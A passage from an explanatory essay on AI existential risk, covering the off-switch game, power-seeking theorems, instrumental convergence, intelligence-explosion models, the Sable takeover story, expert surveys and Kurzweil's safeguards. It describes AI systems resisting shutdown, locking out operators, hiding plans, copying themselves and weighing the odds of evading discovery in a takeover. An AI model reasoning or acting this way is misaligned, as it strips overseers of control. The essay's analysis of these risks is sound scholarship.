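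Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This robot leaves its off switch alone because the human's veto helps it achieve its goal of benefiting the human.

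Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and disappears when it has no doubt. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting alone is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9, so the robot gains only 2 by deferring.

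The robot's willingness to defer also depends on how reliable the human is. Suppose that in the 0.9 case the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e, or 9 − 11e. This falls below 7 once e is more than about 18%, and the robot then expects to serve the human better by ignoring her. Sometimes it would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when humans have limited rationality, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

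A robot that is too unsure of what people want is also not much use to them. And if it could learn what they want in some other way, it might disable its off switch first, then gather the information and decide for itself.

The game disproves the idea that every capable agent must resist being switched off. But its robot already has the goal of doing what is best for people and lacks only the details. The proof shows what developers would gain by giving a machine that goal. It offers no protection against a machine that is indifferent to people, such as one whose only goal is to compute digits of pi, because that machine has no reason to treat a human veto as useful information.

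### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how common resistance to shutdown would be across all the goals an agent might have. In a simple example, an agent can shut down, which is one outcome, or stay on and choose among n others. Its reward for each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the n + 1 outcomes is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so it prefers to stay on with probability n/(n + 1). This is 50% when n is 1, 75% when n is 3 and 99% when n is 99. The agent usually prefers to stay on because that gives it more outcomes to choose from, even though it has no survival instinct and on average values shutdown as highly as any other single outcome.

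The theorem covers every way of assigning any given set of rewards to the outcomes, so it doesn't require the rewards to be drawn independently. Suppose the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and the outcomes are shutdown, A and B. There are six ways to match them. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, A or B gets it, so the agent stays on.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state s is

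POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward that an agent starting from s can collect over time, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. E is the average over possible goals, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn at random, spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

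Several assumptions limit what this implies about real machines. The agents in the theorem behave optimally, which no trained system does, and Turner and colleagues leave trained systems for future work. The agents must also look ahead, because one that considers only its next reward gets no benefit from later options. Finally, "most" refers to ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. Developers don't assign rewards by shuffling them, so the share of shuffles that favour staying on does not measure the share of real systems that would resist shutdown.

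Thorstad uses an example he calls Dreamland to show how fragile the counting is. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If this predicted how real agents behave, developers could protect humanity by telling their machines about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. But then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, and n/(n + 1) can't serve as a forecast, since n depends on how finely someone divides up the world.

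The best reply is that a real shutdown prevents an agent from doing almost anything that most goals require, however one counts the outcomes. This is true, but it restates Omohundro's point about usefulness, and the theorem does not support it. The theorem also concerns staying on, which need not hurt anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

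### The objection from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. People compete for status and power because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. No comparable process shaped computers, so a machine could be extremely intelligent without wanting to rule. Turner and colleagues cite both men in suggesting that the fear may come from attributing human traits to machines.

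Bostrom accepts their point about evolution. He wrote that an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring because it had evolved, but an artificial mind need not. His argument doesn't rely on a drive to dominate, however. The agent that locked out its operators did so because that option was worth 9 and the alternative was worth 7. Stuart Russell, who worked on the off-switch game, made the same point about a robot with a household errand: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

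The objection from evolution, like Marcus's point about chess computers, is therefore a good argument against the fear of hostile AI, but it barely weakens the case that an indifferent AI could harm people.

Sceptics have a better argument, based on Omohundro's own definition of a drive. He describes a tendency that is present "unless explicitly counteracted", and designers might counteract it. Engineers who notice an assistant evading its operators can correct it, and they have commercial reasons to do so. This doesn't show that correction will always work, but it shifts the question from what all intelligent agents want to how well developers can train the ones they build.

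Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an article on a Utrecht University website, disputes the chess robot example. A chess program searches through possible moves, and its goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power would help it find better moves, but it would never plan to protect its electricity supply. This is right about chess programs, so the argument applies only to an agent that can represent the off switch and act on it. An agent that operates someone's computer, with access to files, passwords and other programs, could meet that condition.

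### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts much more of Bostrom's picture than Pinker and LeCun do, but still rejects most of Bostrom's conclusion. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants that her desires are a random sample from all possible desires. A number represents how much Sia likes each way the world might go. These numbers are independent of one another and have the same average, and each is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it. Gallow then asks which choices such desires would make rational.

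When Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them is seizing power. With more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases:

- Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. If her liking for each outcome follows a bell curve, her rating of an act with one certain result varies twice as widely as her rating of an even gamble over four results, because good and bad results in the gamble tend to cancel out. The certain act is therefore more often her favourite, and also more often the one she likes least.
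- In many decisions, she leans towards keeping her desires. If she keeps them, she can later choose the prize she now likes best, and if she changes them, she will choose whatever the new desires favour.
- She leans towards choices that lead to more choices. If she can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, with many more prizes to come, she will probably wait, because today's is unlikely to be the best of them all.

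Sia's preference for further choices resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it isn't a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same decision again. Playing leads to more choices, so she is likely to pull the trigger if she commits to a plan in advance. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

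Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but other philosophers dispute even that. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. On their view, an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting the means to anything it wants. The obvious reply is that the agent decides while it still has the old goal, and abandoning that goal would make it less likely to be achieved. Even if an agent could give up its goal without being irrational, it might still resist the change, and that resistance would worry its operators.

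Gallow's results are relevant only to the extent that real AI systems' desires resemble the ones he samples. A random Sia may like or dislike anything, including her own acts, and her desires follow no pattern that would make her prefer more digits of pi to fewer. Developers have no use for such an agent because they want systems that get results, which usually takes time and computing power. For an agent that wants a result, resisting shutdown is worth 9 and complying is worth 7, and this requires no assumption about how desires are distributed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a related reply, deriving the direction of an agent's incentive from premises about persistence rather than from a distribution over goals. It concedes to Gallow that we can't predict what an agent will do from an incentive of unknown size.

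Capable agents built to get results therefore tend to pursue survival and resources. This tendency need not hold for all intelligent agents, and an agent's other values may outweigh it.

### Trained systems and the step to catastrophe

Gallow mentions but does not pursue another doubt about Bostrom's argument, which may weaken it more than Gallow's own results do. Developers train a system for particular tasks, so it is more likely to want to do those tasks than to want something random. It may also have no desires, or not maximise anything. Thorstad adds that language models understand human morality and instructions well. He tested this with a scenario from Russell, in which an AI ordered to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would do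 this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

A model's refusal in conversation is limited evidence of how it will act, because under the orthogonality thesis a system can understand what people value without acting on it. Researchers have to find out by experiment what models do when they can act. When training goes wrong, the resulting behavior is not always random. Thorstad himself describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys for their own sake and ignored the chests where keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems, that broader training makes such errors rarer, and that no known case is close to being misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe. His reply is reasonable for these examples, but it assumes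 that training will keep working in situations that developers could not rehearse.

An agent doesn't have to be a maximiser to resist shutdown. A system that completes long tasks by anticipating obstacles might treat an interruption as one more obstacle, unless its training has taught it to accept interruptions. But the argument that an AI would use up the planet depends mostly on maximisation. Bostrom's paper-clip checker and his pi machine keep acquiring resources because no amount of success is enough for them. An agent that settles for a good result or obeys fixed rules doesn't have that reason to expand.

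The step to catastrophe is the weakest part of the argument, both for this reason and because an agent might care about people a little. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation states. A state can seek power without obliterating its rivals, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Similar concern might restrain an AI when harming people would gain it little, but large enough stakes could outweigh that concern, as with the penalty of 5.

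Much then depends on how much power an agent could gain. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but may have limited use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An AI that could not overpower humanity might do better by trading with people or obeying them, even if it cared nothing for them, so the case for catastrophe depends on how plausible it is that an indifferent AI could overpower humanity.

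## Would greater intelligence be enough to overpower humanity?

A machine that had a reason to push people aside could do little harm without the means. Those who think it would find the means often compare humans to gorillas. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell wrote that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on human decisions. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep their independence alongside machines far more intelligent than they are.

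Gorillas have had no say in whether humans harm or protect them. Most of the harm comes from indifference, as farmers and miners clear forests for the land and hunters kill gorillas for meat. But mountain gorillas have increased since the 1980s to more than a thousand because conservationists decided to protect them.

The comparison supports the claim that Kurzweil conceded. A stronger species that was there first can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one, even if the more intelligent species does not hate it. In terms of the formula given earlier, this is a reason to think disaster would be likely if a far more intelligent AI existed and did not care about people.

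The gorilla comparison is much weaker evidence about whether people will ever face such an AI. AI developers design their systems, choose what to teach them and test their behaviour, and gorillas did none of this with the first humans. Developers can also study a system while it is still weak and release only the versions that behave well. Russell replies that making something does not guarantee control over it. That is true, but developers still have many chances to intervene that gorillas never had.

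Another weakness of the gorilla comparison is that human intelligence took a long time to turn into power. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time it posed no threat to the survival of gorillas. People became dangerous to them only after many generations had accumulated tools, knowledge and ways of cooperating in large numbers. Even a very intelligent person, alone and unarmed, could not overpower a gorilla. A clever machine might also need a long time to become powerful. But a language model starts with more knowledge than the first humans had, because its training data contain a large part of what people have written down. It lacks people's factories, armies and legal rights, and the disagreement is largely about how fast it could gain the use of them.

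### Speed, copies and coordination

Software has some advantages over people, such as speed, that have little to do with deeper insight. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that run through billions of cycles in the same time. A processor cycle isn't equivalent to a thought, so the ratio doesn't measure how much faster a machine would think, but a language model can already read a long report in seconds.

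Copying matters more, because a human expert takes about 25 years to raise and educate, while a second copy of a trained model needs only a computer to run on. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a system that is no cleverer than a good engineer but works five times as fast. The copies work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. Together they do the work of 100,000 × 5 × 4.2 = 2.1 million engineers. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a system with only human ability could become formidable.

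Copies might also coordinate better than people, since they can share everything they learn and may all have the same goal. Real agents have already cooperated without anyone asking them to. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how about 700 OpenAI agents broke into another AI company's systems that summer to solve a problem. But identical copies share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool them all.

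### Good's intelligence explosion

In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make.

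Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that Good attached a condition to his claim, which was that the machine remain sufficiently controllable. Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and he thought science fiction sometimes deserved to be taken seriously. He later advised Kubrick on *2001*. He predicted that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, but it did not.

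The argument does not show that a machine able to improve its own design would cause an intelligence explosion. Each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer to make. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI, that doubling their ability doubles the speed of their research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third takes 6.75. Each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last, so five doublings, a 32-fold increase, take a little over three years. If each doubling instead needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows and there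 is no explosion. In this model, progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before.

Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of the intelligence explosion have not given good enough reasons to expect a fast one. One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

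The returns diminished strikingly, but not enough to rule out an explosion. Chip density doubled about 21 times in the period, so an 18-fold rise means each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the one before, far below the factor of two. Thorstad closes part of this gap by arguing that doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence. Chess programs, for instance, have gained a roughly constant number of rating points with each doubling of computing power. If the same holds for research ability, enormous growth in computing power might produce only steady growth in what the machines can discover.

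He also stresses that experiments are a bottleneck in AI research, because they take time on scarce computers. Suppose each doubling of ability still needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, but the number of computers stays fixed, so each doubling speeds up research by only 1.4 times. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.4, or nearly 13 months, and progress gradually slows down instead of exploding as it did in the earlier case.

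Defenders can reply that the explosion need not last long, since a 32-fold gain in three years would change the balance of power even if progress stopped there. More able systems might also need fewer experiments. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to settle the matter, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

By 2026, AI systems were doing a significant share of the work in AI research. People still set the priorities for the OpenAI system mentioned earlier, so it falls short of Good's machine, which would also be better than people at choosing which problems to work on.

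The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) comes closer to the idea on a small scale. It is a programming agent that proposes changes to its own code, tests each new version on a set of programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a standard test of software repair rose from 20% to 50%. Some of the changes improved its ability to make further changes. But the agent improved only its tools and working methods, while its underlying language model, the source of most of its intelligence, stayed the same. Klainerman accepts that such systems improve themselves but adds that this does not by itself show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

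If AI were speeding up its own development, equal improvements would arrive at shorter and shorter intervals even if a company hired nobody and bought no more computers. Companies are adding both staff and computers, so faster progress alone can't prove that AI is causing it.

Mathematics shows how far AI can get when experiments don't hold it back, because the work needs no laboratory and a program can check a formal proof in minutes. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. Research on AI falls between mathematics and biology. Testing an idea costs less than testing a new drug, but the most informative tests can occupy a data centre for weeks.

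Researchers disagree on whether the process has begun. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26% thought that AI could already help build a better version of itself that would continue the process with little human involvement. Another 21% expected this within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. The sample was small and anyone with a preprint on AI could qualify, so the poll is better evidence of disagreement than of average opinion. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project are more definite. According to the title of their November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 after all. No measurements so far confirm this forecast.

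### How would a program beat eight billion people?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the most pessimistic view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nothing limits machine intelligence to the human level. They also argue that because modern AI is trained rather than written line by line, developers can't read its plans, and it will end up with different goals from the ones they train for. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* notes that Yudkowsky declines to put a percentage on the risk and expects everyone to die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

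The book includes a story about how this might happen. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on a huge number of processors to work on mathematical problems. Sable concludes that it would do better outside the company's control and hides this from the company. It copies itself onto other computers, obtains money and hires people who don't know who they are working for. Later it releases an engineered virus that causes cancers. Governments desperate for treatments give AI more computers, laboratories and robots, and once machines can maintain themselves, Sable no longer needs people. Throughout the story, Sable is indifferent to people rather than hateful.

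Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events will follow this course. They compare humanity's position with that of someone playing Stockfish, a leading chess program. The player can't predict Stockfish's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but can safely predict that it will win. This is why a lack of detail doesn't refute their argument. But the comparison assumes that both sides start with equal resources, as chess players do, and Yudkowsky and Soares need to prove that. Any competent player would beat Stockfish if it started with only a king and two pawns against a full set, and humanity starts with the power stations, the laboratories and the armies.

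In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus, since many scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Soares suggested that such an AI might not need a person if it had access to an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, was unconvinced. He said that everything from the temperature to the order of the steps has to be right, and that if designing a working organism were that simple, designing drugs would be easy too.

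Xing's point is about plans with many steps. If a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of working, the whole plan succeeds about 11% of the time. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is roughly 90%, so low odds alone would not stop an AI that had many copies and could keep trying. But if each failed attempt carries a 20% risk that people discover the plan and end it, the overall chance of success drops to about 38%, however many attempts the AI makes. At a 50% risk of discovery, it is 19%. Greater intelligence would raise the odds of each step working, and better monitoring would raise the risk of discovery, so the outcome depends on both.

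Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to this whole style of argument. She told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be open to disproof so that it doesn't become a religious one. Her objection is fair when a scenario's defenders replace every step that someone refutes, but some of the premises can be tested, including whether AI systems can get around security measures, deceive their operators or carry out long plans in the physical world.

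### Intelligence, power and the pace of adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest sceptical case in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They think the danger lies in power, meaning the ability to change the world, rather than in intelligence. Humans have become more powerful through technology, while their brains have stayed the same. They see AI as part of that technology, so it makes people more powerful too. They also doubt that extra intelligence always helps much. Election results, for example, depend partly on chance, so they expect trained people with simple tools to forecast them about as well as any machine.

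The other half of their case is that AI's effects will come slowly. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the products companies build on them and the spread of those products through the economy. Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, given for the World Bank, illustrates the stages with programming: a language model is the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people who make their own simple apps with it are early adopters. He sees a big gap between models and useful products, and says tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. The spread of products takes longest. Factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Regulation and caution slow adoption further where mistakes can kill, as in medicine. Aalborg University, in a summary for a course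 on AI policy, describes the essay as arguing that the effects will take decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

If this is right, an AI would for a long time have few means of taking over. It also suggests why films make it look easy for a clever program to become ruler of the world. Skynet's control of the missiles is part of the premise, and the president hands Colossus its missiles, so neither machine has to work out how to get them.

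Critics deny that slow change would make AI a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when machines replaced muscles in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to work that needed brains, but it is unclear what work they would move to when machines replace brains.

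Willing customers took forty years to reorganise their factories, but an AI acting against its owners' wishes would not have to wait for customers to adopt it. It could work through stolen accounts and hired people from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI could persuade people to act against their own interests much better than a skilled human could, but it might not have to. Paying people would often be enough, as long as they didn't know what they were helping to do.

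An AI's weak point would be its dependence on infrastructure that people maintain. It runs on chips that only a handful of factories can make, with electricity from grids that people repair. If everyone died tomorrow, the data centres would soon stop working. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive and working until robots could replace them, as Sable does. This is a good argument against sudden extinction in the next few years. It is a weaker argument against an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will, because a ruler can depend on its subjects. Colossus, for example, needs people but rules them by threatening to kill them.

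People may also give AI power voluntarily, in which case it would not have to seize factories or armies. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in war, and that they hand over more power as AI automates more of the economy. Slow adoption gives people more time to notice problems, but it still leads to dependence on AI unless their ability to supervise it keeps pace with its adoption.

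Greater intelligence alone would probably not enable a system to overpower humanity if people kept it isolated, watched it closely and could switch it off, although a system far beyond human ability might find ways out of isolation that its makers had not considered. Intelligence might well be enough for a system that was already running much of the economy. How likely a system is to be kept isolated or given that much control depends on developers, governments and markets as much as on the machines.

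### What do experts estimate?

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016, it has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals about the future of the field. Its October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants. One question asked how likely progress in AI was to cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Some very high answers pulled the mean well above the median.

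AI Impacts ran the next round of the survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, gives the figures. The median answer to the same question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more.

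The mean, which rose by about two points, gives a better idea of how much opinion moved than the doubled median does. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double the median. The median is 10% because 51% of answers were 10% or above. If that share had been a little under half, the median would probably have been close to 5% again.

The wording affects the answers too. In 2023 AI Impacts gave different versions of the question to different groups, and one version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than that of the outcome overall. Yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, as a film does. *Will Humanity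 Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, gave a probability of at least 10%.

Forecasts of timing are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, down from 2061 in the first survey. When AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, their answer was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and the researchers who ran the survey can't clearly explain it either. It suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed one when asked.

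Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised a more basic objection to the 2023 round, that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. The respondents may also be unrepresentative. In 2024 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about one in ten, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. A public event on AI risk at Harvard shows how much selection can matter. The audience answered a similar question before the talks began, and their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. These people had chosen to attend, so they probably differ far more from the profession than AI Impacts' respondents do.

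A researcher who gives 10% also may not think much about extinction. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. In the 2024 survey, 83% were seriously worried about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual experts' estimates of the risk, from under 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. Klainerman reports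 estimates from two other researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50%, with no time frame given. Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These numbers aren't all estimates of the same outcome. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training methods behind today's chatbots, appears on such lists with 46%. That figure comes from a 2023 post, where it was his probability that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and of most people dying within those ten years at 20%. In September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term but gave no number, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction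 warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Estimating the danger also requires more than expertise in building AI. Someone who knows how quickly models improve may know little about how hard it is to spread a disease, defend a power grid or get governments to act together. The surveys are good evidence that many people in the field take the danger seriously, but their specific estimates are unreliable because there are no past AI takeovers from which anyone could have learned to make such forecasts.

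The popularity of 10% as an estimate of existential risk from AI can mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 language models. The median was 10.0%, and nine out of ten estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human researchers. The models had probably absorbed published polls from their training data, so their agreement adds no new evidence. People who have read the same polls may also be repeating the number.

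## Would Kurzweil's safeguards work?

Kurzweil doubts the films' scenarios because he expects several protections to be in place before a dangerous AI could act. He thinks people will merge with AI, that billions of them will share it, that friendly AI can defend them against unfriendly AI, and that guidelines and better institutions will keep the technology safe. But in *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that there can be no absolute protection against "strong AI", his term for AI at the human level and beyond, and he admitted that his main strategy was vague and not foolproof.

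Some of these protections would help against a hostile or indifferent AI, and others against people who misuse an obedient one, a danger the formula given earlier doesn't include.

### Merging with AI

Kurzweil's claim that AI will share our values "because it will be us" depends on a forecast about devices in the brain. In the Computer History Museum interview, he pointed out that surgeons could already put a pea-sized computer into the brain of a Parkinson's patient. He estimated that technology shrinks by a factor of 100 per decade, or 100,000 in 25 years, so such devices would be the size of a blood cell by about 2034. Millions of them would enter the brain through the bloodstream, without surgery, and connect it to the internet.

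Kurzweil expected that by the 2030s he would be able to borrow extra brain capacity from the cloud. When Hochman (2016) asked him in *the Playboy interview* what this would feel like, he imagined seeing his boss at Google approach and having three seconds to think of something clever to say. He would use the extra capacity for two of those seconds. In his 2024 book, quoted in Human Life Review, he still predicts "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud".

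Brain implants in 2026 are a long way from that. On 25 November, Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced that the American regulator had allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial in patients with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people (Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). The company had worked with just over 30 participants by then. Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant. The procedure still requires skull surgery, after which a robot threads electrodes into the brain.

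China has gone further with a simpler device. In March its regulator approved Neuracle's implant for commercial use in people with partial paralysis. The implant had reportedly been tested in 36 patients, according to Bloomberg's *China approves first brain-computer interface product for commercial use*. It sits outside the brain's outermost membrane and works with a robotic glove that helps patients grip objects. In July a patient in Shanghai became the first person anywhere to receive a commercially approved implant of this kind, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026).

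These devices restore lost abilities and don't extend anyone's intelligence. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relays the company's own figures, reports that several participants can send 8 to 10 bits per second to a computer, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. An able-bodied person achieves about the same with a mouse. This is a great gain for a paralysed person, but it would add little for someone who can already use a mouse.

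The number of people with implants is also a problem. The head of a rival company, quoted in The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients*, takes Musk's promise of "high-volume production" to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising to the low thousands. Kurzweil would object that this is linear thinking. But even if 100 people can control a computer through an implant today and that number doubles every year, it would not pass a billion until about 2050, two decades after he expects machines to match human intelligence. His own schedule also puts the protection after the danger, with human-level AI arriving in 2029 and the connection to the cloud some time in the 2030s.

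Kurzweil's reply is that the merger has already begun. He told Hochman that the phone on his belt was part of who he was, and that the fact that it was outside his body was an "arbitrary distinction". He says in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that AI "did not come from Mars" and that people are expanding who they are by building it. The magazine identifies him as an adviser to Subsense, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces, so he has a professional interest in the idea.

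But the loose kind of merger doesn't give an AI human values. Someone who carries a phone everywhere has no say in the goals of the software that selects her news. A much closer merger might work if the AI ran as part of a human mind and had no goals of its own, but nobody knows how to build that. Virtual neurons in the cloud would presumably run on a company's computers, and if that system were misaligned, a direct connection to people's brains would make it more dangerous.

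The philosopher Susan Schneider, also quoted by Fortune, argues that after enough changes to a brain, the person who remains may no longer be the one who agreed to them. If she is right, the merger might preserve neither the person nor the values it was supposed to protect. Kurzweil came close to conceding something similar in 2005, when he wrote that the era of merged intelligence would eventually give way to a "postbiological" one, in which he could only hope that human values would remain influential.

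In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) objected to the word "us", asking, "But which of us?" He answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful first and later, if they allowed it, everyone else. He noted that nuclear weapons also belong to "us", and that nobody considers this a reason to leave them unregulated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a similar question in September 2026: "aligned to whose values?"

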